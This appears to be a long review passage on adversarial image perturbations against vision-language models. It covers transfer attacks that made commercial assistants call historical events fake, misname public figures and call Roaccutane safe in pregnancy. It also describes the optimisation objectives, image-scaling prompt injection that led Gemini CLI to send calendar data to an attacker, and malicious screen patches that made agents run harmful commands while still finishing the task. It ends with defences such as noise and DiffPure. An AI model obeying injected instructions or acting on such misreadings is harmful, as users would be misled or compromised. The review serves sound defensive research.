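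The researchers then showed the images to six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. They knew nothing about the closed models' weights or system prompts and didn't use Llama's public weights, so the attack relied entirely on transfer. Llama 4 Maverick dates from April 2025 and the other five from February to April 2026. Providers replace their models often, so the success rates may not hold for later ones.

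Zhang and colleagues deliberately used only old methods, to show how little skill an attacker needs. In 2016, other researchers proposed attacking several public models at once, and PGD is almost as old.

### Historical photographs that models called fake

For the first large test, the researchers perturbed eight photographs of well-documented events towards the phrase "fake news". The events included the Apollo 11 moon landing, the attacks of September 11, the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau and Japan's surrender in 1945. The researchers asked each model to verify each photo five times and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the replies. They counted an attack as successful if the model called the event fake.

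| Model | Share of replies that called the event fake | Replies out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 15 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 19 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 27 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | 40 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the attack fooled every model except Claude most of the time, but it fooled Qwen less than half the time. For seven of the eight photos, every model called the event fake at least once in five tries. So if many people ask about the same photo, some will probably get the false answer, even from Claude.

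The 100% score for Gemini is for an image-generating model. In most other tests, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was often the hardest model to mislead, so the score is a poor guide to how Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done here.

It is also unclear how many of the replies come from the phrase "fake news". When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether the moon landing was real or fabricated, it answered that the image looked altered or synthetic, which was true because they had altered it. In a separate test with a perturbed portrait, models could identify the manipulated image in a pair, and they cited visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore be reactions to the noise. A perturbation of the same strength towards a neutral phrase would settle this, but the researchers report no such comparison with these rates, nor how often the models called the unaltered photos fake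 or altered. The user gets a false answer about history either way, but if noise causes some of the verdicts, the poster controls less of the answer than the rates suggest.

### Public figures mistaken for one another

The test on faces is better evidence that the poster can choose what a model perceives, because noise alone would not make a model name one particular wrong person. Zhang and colleagues took photographs of ten public figures, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan, Donald Trump and Taylor Swift, and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine people, making 90 images. They asked four models to identify the person in each image. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people.

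| Model | Named the person the poster chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

The models nearly always failed to identify the real person, but they named the intended person much less often. Again, causing a wrong answer is easier than causing a specific one, though the gap is far smaller than in Liu and Lao's experiment. Someone posting an image to make a language model output a chosen sentence has to get particular words out of it. Here they only have to make the model mistake one face for another, and the model supplies the name.

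A larger perturbation budget helped a lot. At 4/255, all four models almost never named the intended person, and they did so much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. Running more rounds of computation helped less, and most of the gain came in the first 10,000. After that, Gemini named the intended person slightly less often, perhaps because the perturbation began to fit the public encoders too closely.

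Perturbations also worked better when the two people looked alike. They succeeded more often between people of the same gender and least often when a photo of a man had to pass for a woman, with an average success rate of 23%. Photos of white and South Asian celebrities reached 62% within their own group, while no combination involving a Black celebrity exceeded 29%. The researchers warn against reading much into these differences, since each racial group had only two or three people and the photos also differed in pose and angle.

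Zhang and colleagues perturbed screenshots of two news articles towards a photo of Elon Musk and asked models whom each article was about. The first article reported an arrest for drug dealing. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered "Musk" in all five attempts, GPT 5.4 and Claude declined to identify anyone, and Gemini and Llama named neither Musk nor the real subject. The second article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and gave his name in the text, but every model except Llama named Musk in every attempt, including GPT 5.4 and Claude. A provider's rule against identifying people therefore doesn't reliably prevent this error. The researchers suggest that those two models were more cautious about the first article because it concerned a crime.

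A user who checks the photo with a reverse image search may also be misled. Google's search returned results about Musk for a perturbed photo of Donald Trump, although it recognised the original. Google, Bing and Yandex returned only generic results for a perturbed photo of the serial killer Ted Bundy. Two photos are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an assistant that can use image search might not correct its mistake.

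### Medicine, food and shopping

The most alarming results each come from a single image. Some of these images misled several models, which is evidence that the attack doesn't depend on one company's product. But a single photo can't show how often the attack works on other photos of medicines or watches.

| What the image shows | What the perturbation imitates | What happened | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
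| Roaccutane | Natalben, a prenatal supplement | Five of six models called it safe in pregnancy | 32/255 |
| Tylenol, a common painkiller | Roaccutane | Grok warned of severe harm to the baby | 32/255 |
| Death cap | Oyster mushroom | Grok called it safe to eat | 8/255 |
| Pufferfish | Rockfish | Grok recommended cooking it at home and gave a recipe | 8/255 |
| A $50 watch | A $10,000 Rolex | All models preferred it to a $440 Casio | 8/255 |
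| Worn-out shoes | Nike Air Jordans | Grok preferred them to a new pair | 16/255 |
| A watch made of candy | Apple Watch | ChatGPT Atlas recommended it | 8/255 |
| Apple Watch | A toy candy watch | Models switched to a cheaper Samsung watch | 4/255 |

The Roaccutane image is the strongest of these demonstrations because every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro called the drug safe in all five attempts. Gemini recognised the drug and gave a warning. The mistake would be most dangerous for someone who doesn't recognise the package and has no other reason to doubt the answer.

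The Tylenol image has the opposite effect, causing Grok to warn the user against a medicine that doctors consider safe in pregnancy. Zhang and colleagues chose it because the warning repeats a popular conspiracy theory about the drug. The warning came from a misreading of the image, not from the theory. Grok identified the drug as Roaccutane and gave a warning that is correct for Roaccutane, while the user saw Tylenol in the same image.

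In the shopping tests, where the models chose between products, every model preferred the Casio until the researchers altered the photo of the cheaper watch. When the researchers altered a photo of an Apple Watch to make it lose the comparison, Zhang and colleagues write in one place that "most" of the six models changed their recommendation and in another that "all" did. This attack worked at 4/255, a budget at which the attack on faces almost always failed. The size of perturbation needed therefore depends heavily on the pair of images and on the question. The Apple Watch probably only has to look cheap to lose a comparison, whereas a face has to resemble one particular person.

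ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an AI agent that can read pages for the user. The researchers gave it a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" after replacing one product photo with the perturbed candy watch. Atlas recommended that product and called it "more premium" than the others. A dishonest seller would want a result like this, but the researchers edited the screenshot themselves rather than uploading the photo to Amazon, which might have resized or compressed it.

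The study also found that perturbed images can get past the content filters of commercial services.

### Where the attack fails

Commercial models read text in images well, which makes them harder to mislead. When the researchers perturbed only the photographs in the two news articles, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they perturbed the whole screenshot, including the text, unless the user asked what the article said about the person. In that case, the model read the headline, searched the web and found the right name.

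Packages with large lettering needed a larger, more visible perturbation, with a budget of 32/255. Zhang and colleagues write that even the smaller perturbations tend to leave faint traces of the target, especially in high-resolution images, and that an attentive user could notice them.

An answer can also reveal the attack. Grok justified its choice of the worn-out shoes by their "Air Jordan styling", although the shoes had no brand. When the researchers asked an open question about the Tylenol photo, Grok explained its false warning at length and named Roaccutane. When they asked for a single sentence, it gave only the warning. The question about Roaccutane in the study's opening example also asks for "the bottom line" without explanations. Some users write such questions, but the person who posts the image can't make them do so. The demonstrations with short answers therefore make the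 attack look harder to notice than it would be if the user let the assistant explain its answer.

The researchers selected the images by hand, looking for target images that a model would describe in the desired way and for pairs of original and target on which the perturbation could work. They also say that their examples are not cherry-picked, and the tests on historical photos and faces do include the failures. They call their success rates strict lower bounds, because an attacker can try several images in private and publish the one that works. This is true for a determined poster who can freely choose the images, but it doesn't follow that somebody could perturb any given photo and mislead GPT 5.4 two times out of three.

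Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no reply. Grok 4.2, released two weeks after the report, called the historical events fake in 39 of 40 replies, though xAI would have had very little time to fix the weakness by then. The researchers decided to publish anyway, arguing that the weakness exists whether or not they describe it and that defenders need to know about it.

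### Earlier and stronger attacks

The results fit earlier work on commercial models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They also attacked versions of Claude and Gemini, but the 90% figure does not cover those models.

Li and colleagues first studied why older attacks failed. Those attacks spread perturbations almost evenly over the image, and the perturbations contained little recognisable detail. The commercial models ignored them or detected only that something was odd. When older attacks failed on Gemini 2.0, 45% to 76% of its descriptions were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". For GPT-4o, the figure was 6% to 21%.

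Their remedy is to compare pieces of the image instead of the whole. In each round, the program cuts out a random part of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding towards that of the target:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\Big(f_j\big(T(x+\delta)\big),\; f_j\big(T'(t)\big)\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the target image and $f_1$ to $f_m$ are public encoders, three versions of CLIP. $T$ is the random crop, which covers between half and all of the image. $T'$ is either a similar crop of the target or the whole target. Because each round uses a new crop, each region of the image has to resemble something in the target by itself. The perturbation therefore acquires recognisable detail, especially near the centre, where the crops overlap.

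In one comparison, matching whole images produced the highest similarity on the public encoders but the lowest success on the commercial models. An attacker who optimises too narrowly for the public encoders therefore produces a perturbation that works poorly on other models.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a newer model. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, and found plain transfer less effective on commercial models than on open ones. It therefore combined several public models and added random changes to the input, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) includes sample captions that Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 wrote for perturbed images, but individual captions can't show how often an attack succeeds.

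In these papers, an attack often counts as successful if the model describes the target when asked for a caption. To give dangerous advice or recommend the wrong watch, the model must also draw a conclusion from what it perceives. Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is to show that models do this.

### Why misreadings transfer and image jailbreaks mostly don't

Jailbreak images rarely work on a second model, which is puzzling given these results, because they are also made by optimising pixels. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimised on, usually within 500 rounds, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models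 at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that images transferred only between nearly identical models. They tested four models that started from the same weights and differed only in some of their training data. A judge model scored how harmful and useful the replies were. An image made for one model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the model it was made for. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes.

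Two of the models started from identical parts but were trained differently. For one, the developers trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. For the other, they trained both together from the beginning. No jailbreak transferred between the two models. Since the projector was the part whose early training differed, Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the way it passes the image to the language model determines whether a jailbreak transfers.

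Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, turn this suspicion into a theory. They distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to its internal numbers, and illustrate the difference with two simple models that always give the same answers:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = \tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x), \quad \text{with } \tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x) \text{ and } \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

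The first model turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and weighs them with $w$ to get an answer. The second rearranges the list with a matrix $Q$ and adjusts the weights to match. Both models give the same answer for every input, so an attacker who changes the input changes both answers equally. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal list instead, the first answer shifts by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$, which are usually different.

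Suppose $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best possible attack on the first model. The effect on the second model is then as likely to point the wrong way as the right way, and its average size, relative to the first, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the length of the list. With 4,096 numbers, a common length in language models of seven billion parameters, the second model feels about 1.2% of the effect. The chance that it feels even a tenth is below one in a hundred million. (Gupta and colleagues write that the harm falls exponentially with the length of the list. By their own formula, the average harm falls only with the square root, and it is the chance of a strong effect that falls exponentially.)

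In a VLM, the relevant list of numbers is the projector's output. Gupta and colleagues compared this output across open models and found that no two models represented the same photos in a similar way. A jailbreak image therefore acts like an addition to the language model's internal numbers that suits only one projector. When the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and computed a jailbreak directly on the numbers that enter the language model, it transferred to other models. Someone who posts a photo can't do this, but the result is good evidence that the projector hinders transfer.

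Misreading avoids the obstacle. The poster isn't looking for strange numbers that upset a particular language model, but for an image that encoders treat as an ordinary picture of something else. Gupta and colleagues did not study this case, but their simple model covers it. If the perturbed image has the same internal list as the target $t$ in the first model, it also does in the second:

$$\tilde\phi(x+\delta) = Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = Q^{-1}\phi(t) = \tilde\phi(t)$$

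No matter how the second model rearranges its numbers, it does so in the same way for the perturbed image and the target. In a real VLM, the projector translates the encoder's output for an oyster mushroom into a form the language model can use. A perturbed photo of a death cap that produces the same output gets the same translation. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also exploits this, using only the vision encoder.

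Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, so a match on CLIP carries over only partly to other encoders. Zhang and colleagues believe it carries over because the perturbation contains features of the target that any good encoder would recognise. To demonstrate this, they started with random pixels and adjusted them towards a match with the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The resulting image showed a figure like Musk with a cigarette, along with fragments of the words, and Grok drew Musk smoking when asked for a picture based on it. They also cite Li and colleagues and *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that misreadings transfer consistently. Their explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, since the providers keep their encoders secret. It may also not apply to models that process images and text together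 from the start, without a separate projector. Gupta and colleagues did not examine such models.

Matching embeddings doesn't guarantee transfer either. Shi and colleagues' perturbed photos rarely worked on a second guard model, probably because they computed each perturbation on a single guard and also optimised it for that guard's verdict. Zhang and colleagues used several encoders and didn't optimise for any language model's output.

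This difference matters for whether a company could sabotage a closed rival such as ChatGPT. Perturbations like those of MLLM-Refusal almost never transfer, but someone posting images might have more success by altering a harmless photo so that the rival's assistant mistakes it for something it declines to discuss. None of these studies tried this, so its success rate is unknown.

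## How perturbed images travel from poster to model

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the perturbed file directly to the model. When someone posts an image online, the platform may shrink and compress it, and others may take screenshots of it. These changes can weaken the perturbation. The image also reaches a model only if a user or a piece of software selects it from many others.

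### Five routes

In the simplest case, a user saves an image from a website and uploads it to an assistant with a question. Users of X can skip the download by tagging Grok in a reply to the post. In other cases, software often picks the image. A shopping agent takes screenshots of a results page and processes every product photo and advert on it. A coding tool may open an image in the repository it is working on, and a script that labels an open dataset may send thousands of images to a model overnight.

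| Route | Who handles the file | Who chooses to show it to the model | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download, then upload to an assistant | Platform, user, provider | The user | The user, before uploading it |
| Assistant built into the platform | Platform and provider, sometimes one company | Whoever tags the assistant, which can be the poster | Anyone who reads the thread; the platform, which received the original upload |
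| Agent that views a shop, advert or feed | Shop or advertising network, the agent's software, provider | The agent, in the course of another task | The shop or network, before publication; the user, if they watch the screen |
| Coding tool that opens a repository | Code host, the developer's computer, provider | The tool or the developer | The project's maintainers, when they accept the file |
| Open dataset | The dataset's host and compiler, whoever runs a model on it | A script | The compiler, who may check only a sample |

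People rarely see anything wrong with a perturbed image, so catching the model's error depends more on whether someone compares the image with the answer. On the first two routes, somebody usually has the image on screen when the answer arrives. A user who asks which smartwatch to buy can see that the recommended one is made of candy, but an agent with permission to place orders might buy it before anyone checks.

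The poster has little control over which other images the model processes. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, consider someone who puts perturbed images in adverts or comments without knowing how many other images a model will process with them, or in what order. Their program computes a few universal perturbations, which the poster can add to any photo. It favours perturbations that draw the model's attention from the unaltered images to the perturbed ones, so one advert could make the model answer wrongly about the rest of the page. The attack aims only to make the model's answers wrong, not to make it produce a chosen message.

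### Asking the assistant built into the platform

Grok became freely available in X's threads in March 2025, and people soon began using it to check what they read. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok and to Perplexity, another assistant that users can tag on X, and made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two. Other versions of the count are lower, at almost 1.4 million in the news site Indicator and 1.56 million in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026).

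A perturbed image could affect more than fact-checks. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 by purpose. Users wanted to verify something in 17.8% of them and asked for information in 36.6%, a category that includes questions such as "Who is in this picture?" In the sample, 76.8% of users had called on Grok just once, but this probably understates their experience with it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) puts Grok's output at about 450,000 posts in four days of June 2025, so many of the same people must have asked at other times.

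Few of the fact-checks seem to be about whether a picture is real. In Wack and Warren's 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026, 5% of the answered requests concerned the authenticity of an image or video, which scales up to roughly 250 a day. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers searched for only four phrases, including "is this true" and "is this correct". They left out "is this real", which many people would ask about a photo. Grok can also process a picture when asked to check a written claim, if the post contains one.

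The accuracy of the replies is harder to establish. Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0%. A later version of the study, as Wack and Warren cite it, used 188 posts and found almost no gap, with 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. Because the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, agreement with them can't be treated as an accuracy rate. Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which the assistants' fact-checks shifted people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies, so a wrong answer might well be persuasive too.

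Chatbots appear to do worse with pictures. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, gave seven chatbots ten genuine press photos. Only 14 of 280 answers named the right place, date and photographer, and every chatbot mistook at least one real photo for an AI-generated one. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months of questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models, many of them about pictures or videos. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a channel for developers.

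OpenAI objected because Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the image files. This difference also matters for perturbed images, because an assistant that receives only a link may answer from the post's text or from search results without processing the picture, in which case the perturbation has no effect.

When the assistant does process the picture, a web search may not correct a misreading. According to CJR, most of the chatbots appeared to describe the photo in words and then search for that description. One read "Venice Beach" on a shirt in a photo of the Valencia floods and searched for floods in Venice. If a perturbation makes the model misidentify something as an oyster mushroom, the model will presumably search for oyster mushrooms.

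The clearest example of such a route is an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which reached 6.8 million views during the Israel-Iran conflict of June 2025. The man who uploaded it claimed that it was real, challenged users to check it with Grok, and tagged Grok himself. Grok contradicted him, but users kept asking, and DFRLab collected 312 of its replies. Before a correction from other users appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

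None of this required a perturbation, and with errors so common, few people would suspect one. The uploader's challenge also shows that a poster can ask the first question himself, in public, and choose its wording. If the uploader had perturbed the video and tested it beforehand from a private account, he might have had good reason to expect the answer he wanted.

The correction came from Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Once it appeared, Grok cited it in 67 replies that called the video inauthentic. But only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a visible note. X also does not display notes that confirm a post, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them for the posts in the sample. If a perturbed photo of the moon landing led Grok to call the event fake, X would not display a note confirming that the photo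 was genuine.

Grok's answers often include little that readers could use to check them. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### What compression and resizing do to a perturbation

Platforms compress photos by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and a perturbation consists partly of such detail. JPEG compression divides the picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and represents each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the fine ones most heavily. This rounding mostly removes a perturbation that changes sharply from pixel to pixel, while a faint tint across a whole block is more likely to survive.

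Shrinking an image has a similar effect. Suppose a program halves the width and height by making each new pixel the average of four old ones. If the perturbation raised two of the four values by 8 and lowered the other two by 8, the changes cancel out. If it raised all four by 8, the new value is still 8 too high.

Shi and colleagues measured how well their false alarms on Llama Guard 3 Vision survived such processing. They used a budget of 8/255 and applied one kind of processing at a time.

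| Processing before the guard model | Share of realistic requests blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 67.0% |
| Average smoothing | 61.4% |

Compression therefore reduced the attack's success by about a tenth, and smoothing reduced it by just over a fifth. Much of the perturbation must have been coarse enough to survive, which is consistent with its purpose of making the photo resemble unsafe images in general. Refusals seem more fragile, since random noise almost eliminated them in LLaVA-1.5. However, noise is a different kind of disturbance, and the two experiments used different models.

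These figures are only a rough guide to a real social network, where a photo may go through resizing and compression one after the other, with settings the researchers did not try. A user who then takes a screenshot and crops it adds two more steps. On the other hand, Shi and colleagues did nothing to make their perturbations survive. A poster can prepare for processing by including it in the search:

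$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[L\big(M(T(x+\delta),\, q),\; y\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is a randomly chosen kind of processing, such as compression at a random quality or a random crop, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over all these kinds. As before, $L$ is low when the model $M$ gives the wanted answer $y$ to the question $q$. The program looks for a perturbation that still works after any of this processing. The random alterations in the attacks on commercial assistants serve a similar purpose.

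A poster doesn't need to know how a platform processes images. He can upload a perturbed photo to an account that nobody follows, download the copy that other users would get, and test it on the model. If it fails, he can try another photo.

Cropping changes which part of the image the model receives and where each detail falls. Many vision encoders divide the image into small squares, so cutting a few pixels from one side can shift the perturbation relative to those squares. A crop may also remove part of the perturbation. Attacks that use random crops while searching for a perturbation, as Li and colleagues' does, should be less affected by cropping.

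A screenshot records the picture as displayed, usually at a different size from the original file. If the screen shows the image at full size, the perturbation can survive almost unchanged. In the Tow Center's test, chatbots sometimes called a downloaded photo AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photo real, or the reverse. Those photos had no perturbation, so different answers for two copies of an image don't prove tampering. Chatbots' answers also vary between attempts, so the change of file may not have caused the difference.

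Platforms and screenshots often remove metadata, the information about the camera, date and place that a photo file can carry. Removing it doesn't affect the perturbation, which is in the pixels, but the user loses clues to where the photo came from, and a chatbot may generate false ones. CJR reports that Microsoft's Copilot wrote that it had read the metadata of an uploaded screenshot that had none, and attributed a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

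### When shrinking an image reveals a hidden message

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that an image can look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions after a program shrinks it. The company used such images against the web version of Gemini, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI service Genspark and several of Google's developer tools.

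The method works because programs that shrink images give some pixels more weight than others. Bicubic interpolation, a common technique, computes each new pixel from a square of 16 old ones and gives the middle ones far more weight. For example, when the widely used OpenCV library shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height this way, each of the four middle pixels has a weight of about 35%. The other twelve have small or slightly negative weights. If the attacker brightens one middle pixel by 100 steps, the new pixel becomes about 35 steps brighter. Someone viewing the full-size image from a normal distance sees the change averaged over all 16 pixels, which makes it about 6 steps.

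The attacker therefore chooses the changes $\delta$ to bring the shrunken image close to a target $t$ that contains the message:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\| D(x+\delta) - t \big\|^2$$

$D$ is the shrinking program. In one example, Trail of Bits started from a picture with large dark areas and changed the pixels there that $D$ weights heavily. When the picture was shrunk, the background turned red and the untouched pixels formed black letters. The attacker has to know which program the service uses, so the researchers first sent the service test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and identified the program from how it distorted them.

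In the most serious demonstration, a user gave an image to the Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that programmers run from the command line. The hidden text contained instructions to send the user's calendar data to the attacker. The model did so through a connected service that by default approved such actions without asking. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image, so the user could not see the instructions.

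Trail of Bits recommends previewing what the model receives, which would expose the hidden message because it consists of actual words. A preview would not expose an ordinary perturbation, since the shrunken image still looks like a mushroom or a van. The hidden text is also more fragile than an ordinary perturbation if a social network resizes the image first, because the heavily weighted pixels are no longer where the attacker put them. The method therefore suits files that reach the model at full size, as images in a code repository usually do.

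### Agents that come across images by themselves

An agent that operates a computer takes screenshots to see the screen, then clicks, types or runs commands. A perturbed image anywhere on the screen can influence the agent even if the user never asks about the image. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) calls such images malicious image patches. A poster could spread them through social media posts, adverts, PDF files or desktop wallpapers.

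The poster controls only the patch, which took up about a seventh of the screen in the experiments. The rest of the screen and the user's request can vary. The agent's software draws numbered boxes around buttons and text, then shrinks the screenshot before the VLM receives it. The researchers' program accounted for the boxes and the shrinking as it searched for a patch that made the model write a complete harmful command of 33 or 52 tokens. One command exhausted the computer's memory, and the other opened a website chosen by the attacker. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta.

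A patch computed for one request and one screen always worked on that combination, but never when the rest of the screen was different. The researchers then computed patches for twelve requests and twelve screens at once. The table shows how often these patches worked as an image in a post on the social network Bluesky, with the randomness in the model's replies turned off.

| Situation | Memory command | Website command |
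|---|---|---|
| Requests and screens used in the search | 100% | 100% |
| New requests and screens | 100% | 100% |
| Also a different program for drawing the boxes | 62% | 98% |
| New screens, after the agent had found its own way to the site | 67% | 42% |

With randomness turned on, most rates were lower, and the lowest was 29%. The last row is closest to real use, because the agent's input included a record of several steps it had already taken. Even there, the researchers placed the patch directly on the screenshot instead of uploading it to Bluesky, so the experiment leaves out any compression by the platform. The screenshots also showed the perturbed post first in the feed, which a poster cannot arrange for every user.

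Like most perturbations that dictate a model's words, the patches tended to fail on models that weren't used in the search. One patch worked on the three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision used in the search and failed on a fourth. Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as popular as chatbots. That is true if the failures are spread at random among users. In these experiments, though, success depended mostly on the model, and if everyone's agent runs on a model that the patch doesn't affect, having more users won't help the attacker.

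A patch could also instruct the agent to like or share the post that contains it. Other agents that came across the post would then share it too, spreading it like a computer worm. Aichberger and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. Spreading this way would require many agents that run on the same vulnerable model and have permission to post.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions by putting perturbed patches on web pages and sending agents to visit them. Over 600 attempts with five open or publicly available models, the whole attack succeeded 20.3% of the time. Some agents ran the harmful command and then finished the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have found nothing wrong. The pages were either the researchers' own, hosted on GitHub Pages, or part of a local copy of CSDN, a Chinese site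 for programmers. This setup realistically tests what happens once an agent visits a page, but not whether a patch would get through a social network's processing or an advertising network's checks.

### Whether anyone has done this in practice

None of the attack studies described so far reports finding a perturbed image in circulation that was meant to mislead a VLM's users. The researchers made the images themselves and usually asked the questions too. So the attacks are possible under the conditions tested, but whether they happen outside research, and how often, is unknown.

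However, people have hidden text aimed at AI systems in CVs and in a court filing. An applicant who expects software to read the CV before a person does has a reason to add a sentence that only the software will notice. So does a party to a lawsuit who expects the other side or the court to use AI. Sellers and political campaigners have similar reasons to influence an assistant's answers. The man with the airport video also wanted Grok's approval and asked for it in public.

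Someone who wants to influence an AI system will usually try hidden text before a perturbation. Hidden text takes a minute to add in a word processor and requires no knowledge of the model, and the same sentence can work on several models. A perturbation requires programming skill and computing time, and it may fail against a model whose internals are secret. Perturbations are attractive mainly where text doesn't work, for instance when the poster wants a model to mistake one product for another, or when a filter looks for hidden instructions.

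Hidden text is also easier to discover than a perturbation. A recruiter can find white text on a white page by selecting it or copying it into another program. A perturbation is hard to confirm even by comparing the image with the original photo, because compression also changes the image.

The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for hidden text. Perhaps nobody has tried, or attempts have failed on commercial models or gone unnoticed. A large campaign would be harder to miss, since thousands of users would get the same odd answer about the same image, and on X those answers would be public. A single altered product photo in an online shop might never attract attention.

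## What users, platforms and providers can do against them

Few of the pictures that people show to assistants are likely to be perturbed, so a countermeasure that runs on every image will mostly process unaltered ones. Its effect on those images matters as much as how well it stops attacks. Test results also depend on whether the attacker knew about the countermeasure. A poster who expects one can account for it when computing the perturbation, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

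### Adding noise and cleaning the image

Providers have the most options because they control the model and how images are processed before they reach the encoder. Shao and colleagues tested three countermeasures against MLLM-Refusal on LLaVA-1.5.

| Countermeasure | Refusals with perturbed images | Correct answers with unaltered images | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | 92% | None |
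| Random noise | Near 0% | About 80% | Not measured |
| DiffPure, one step | Below 20% | 82% | 7.95% |
| DiffPure, two steps | Near 0% | 78% | 13.07% |
| Adversarial training | About 60% | Lower | None after training |

The noise was weak. Its standard deviation was 0.02, which is about 5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The perturbation's limit was higher, at 8 steps. DiffPure may remove or add small details when it cleans a picture, which would explain the wrong answers. The samples were small, so the accuracy figures could be off by several percentage points.

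Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, help to explain why weak noise works. They compared what LLaVA's language model receives for a perturbed photo with what it receives for the original. Adding noise to the perturbed photos raised the average similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. A perturbation depends on a combination of many pixel values, and noise disrupts that combination more than it disrupts the content of an ordinary photo. They also found that noise hardly reduced performance on unaltered images, whereas Shao and colleagues measured a drop of 12 points. The tests differ in several ways, so a provider would have to measure any loss of performance on its own model.

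Their attacker knew that the provider would add noise but not which random values it would draw, so the attacker computed perturbations that worked on average over many noisy copies. Noise still helped a great deal, but Malik and colleagues write that this protection does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to the defence. Shao and colleagues report no adaptive attack on noise or DiffPure, so their near-zero refusal rates are best cases.

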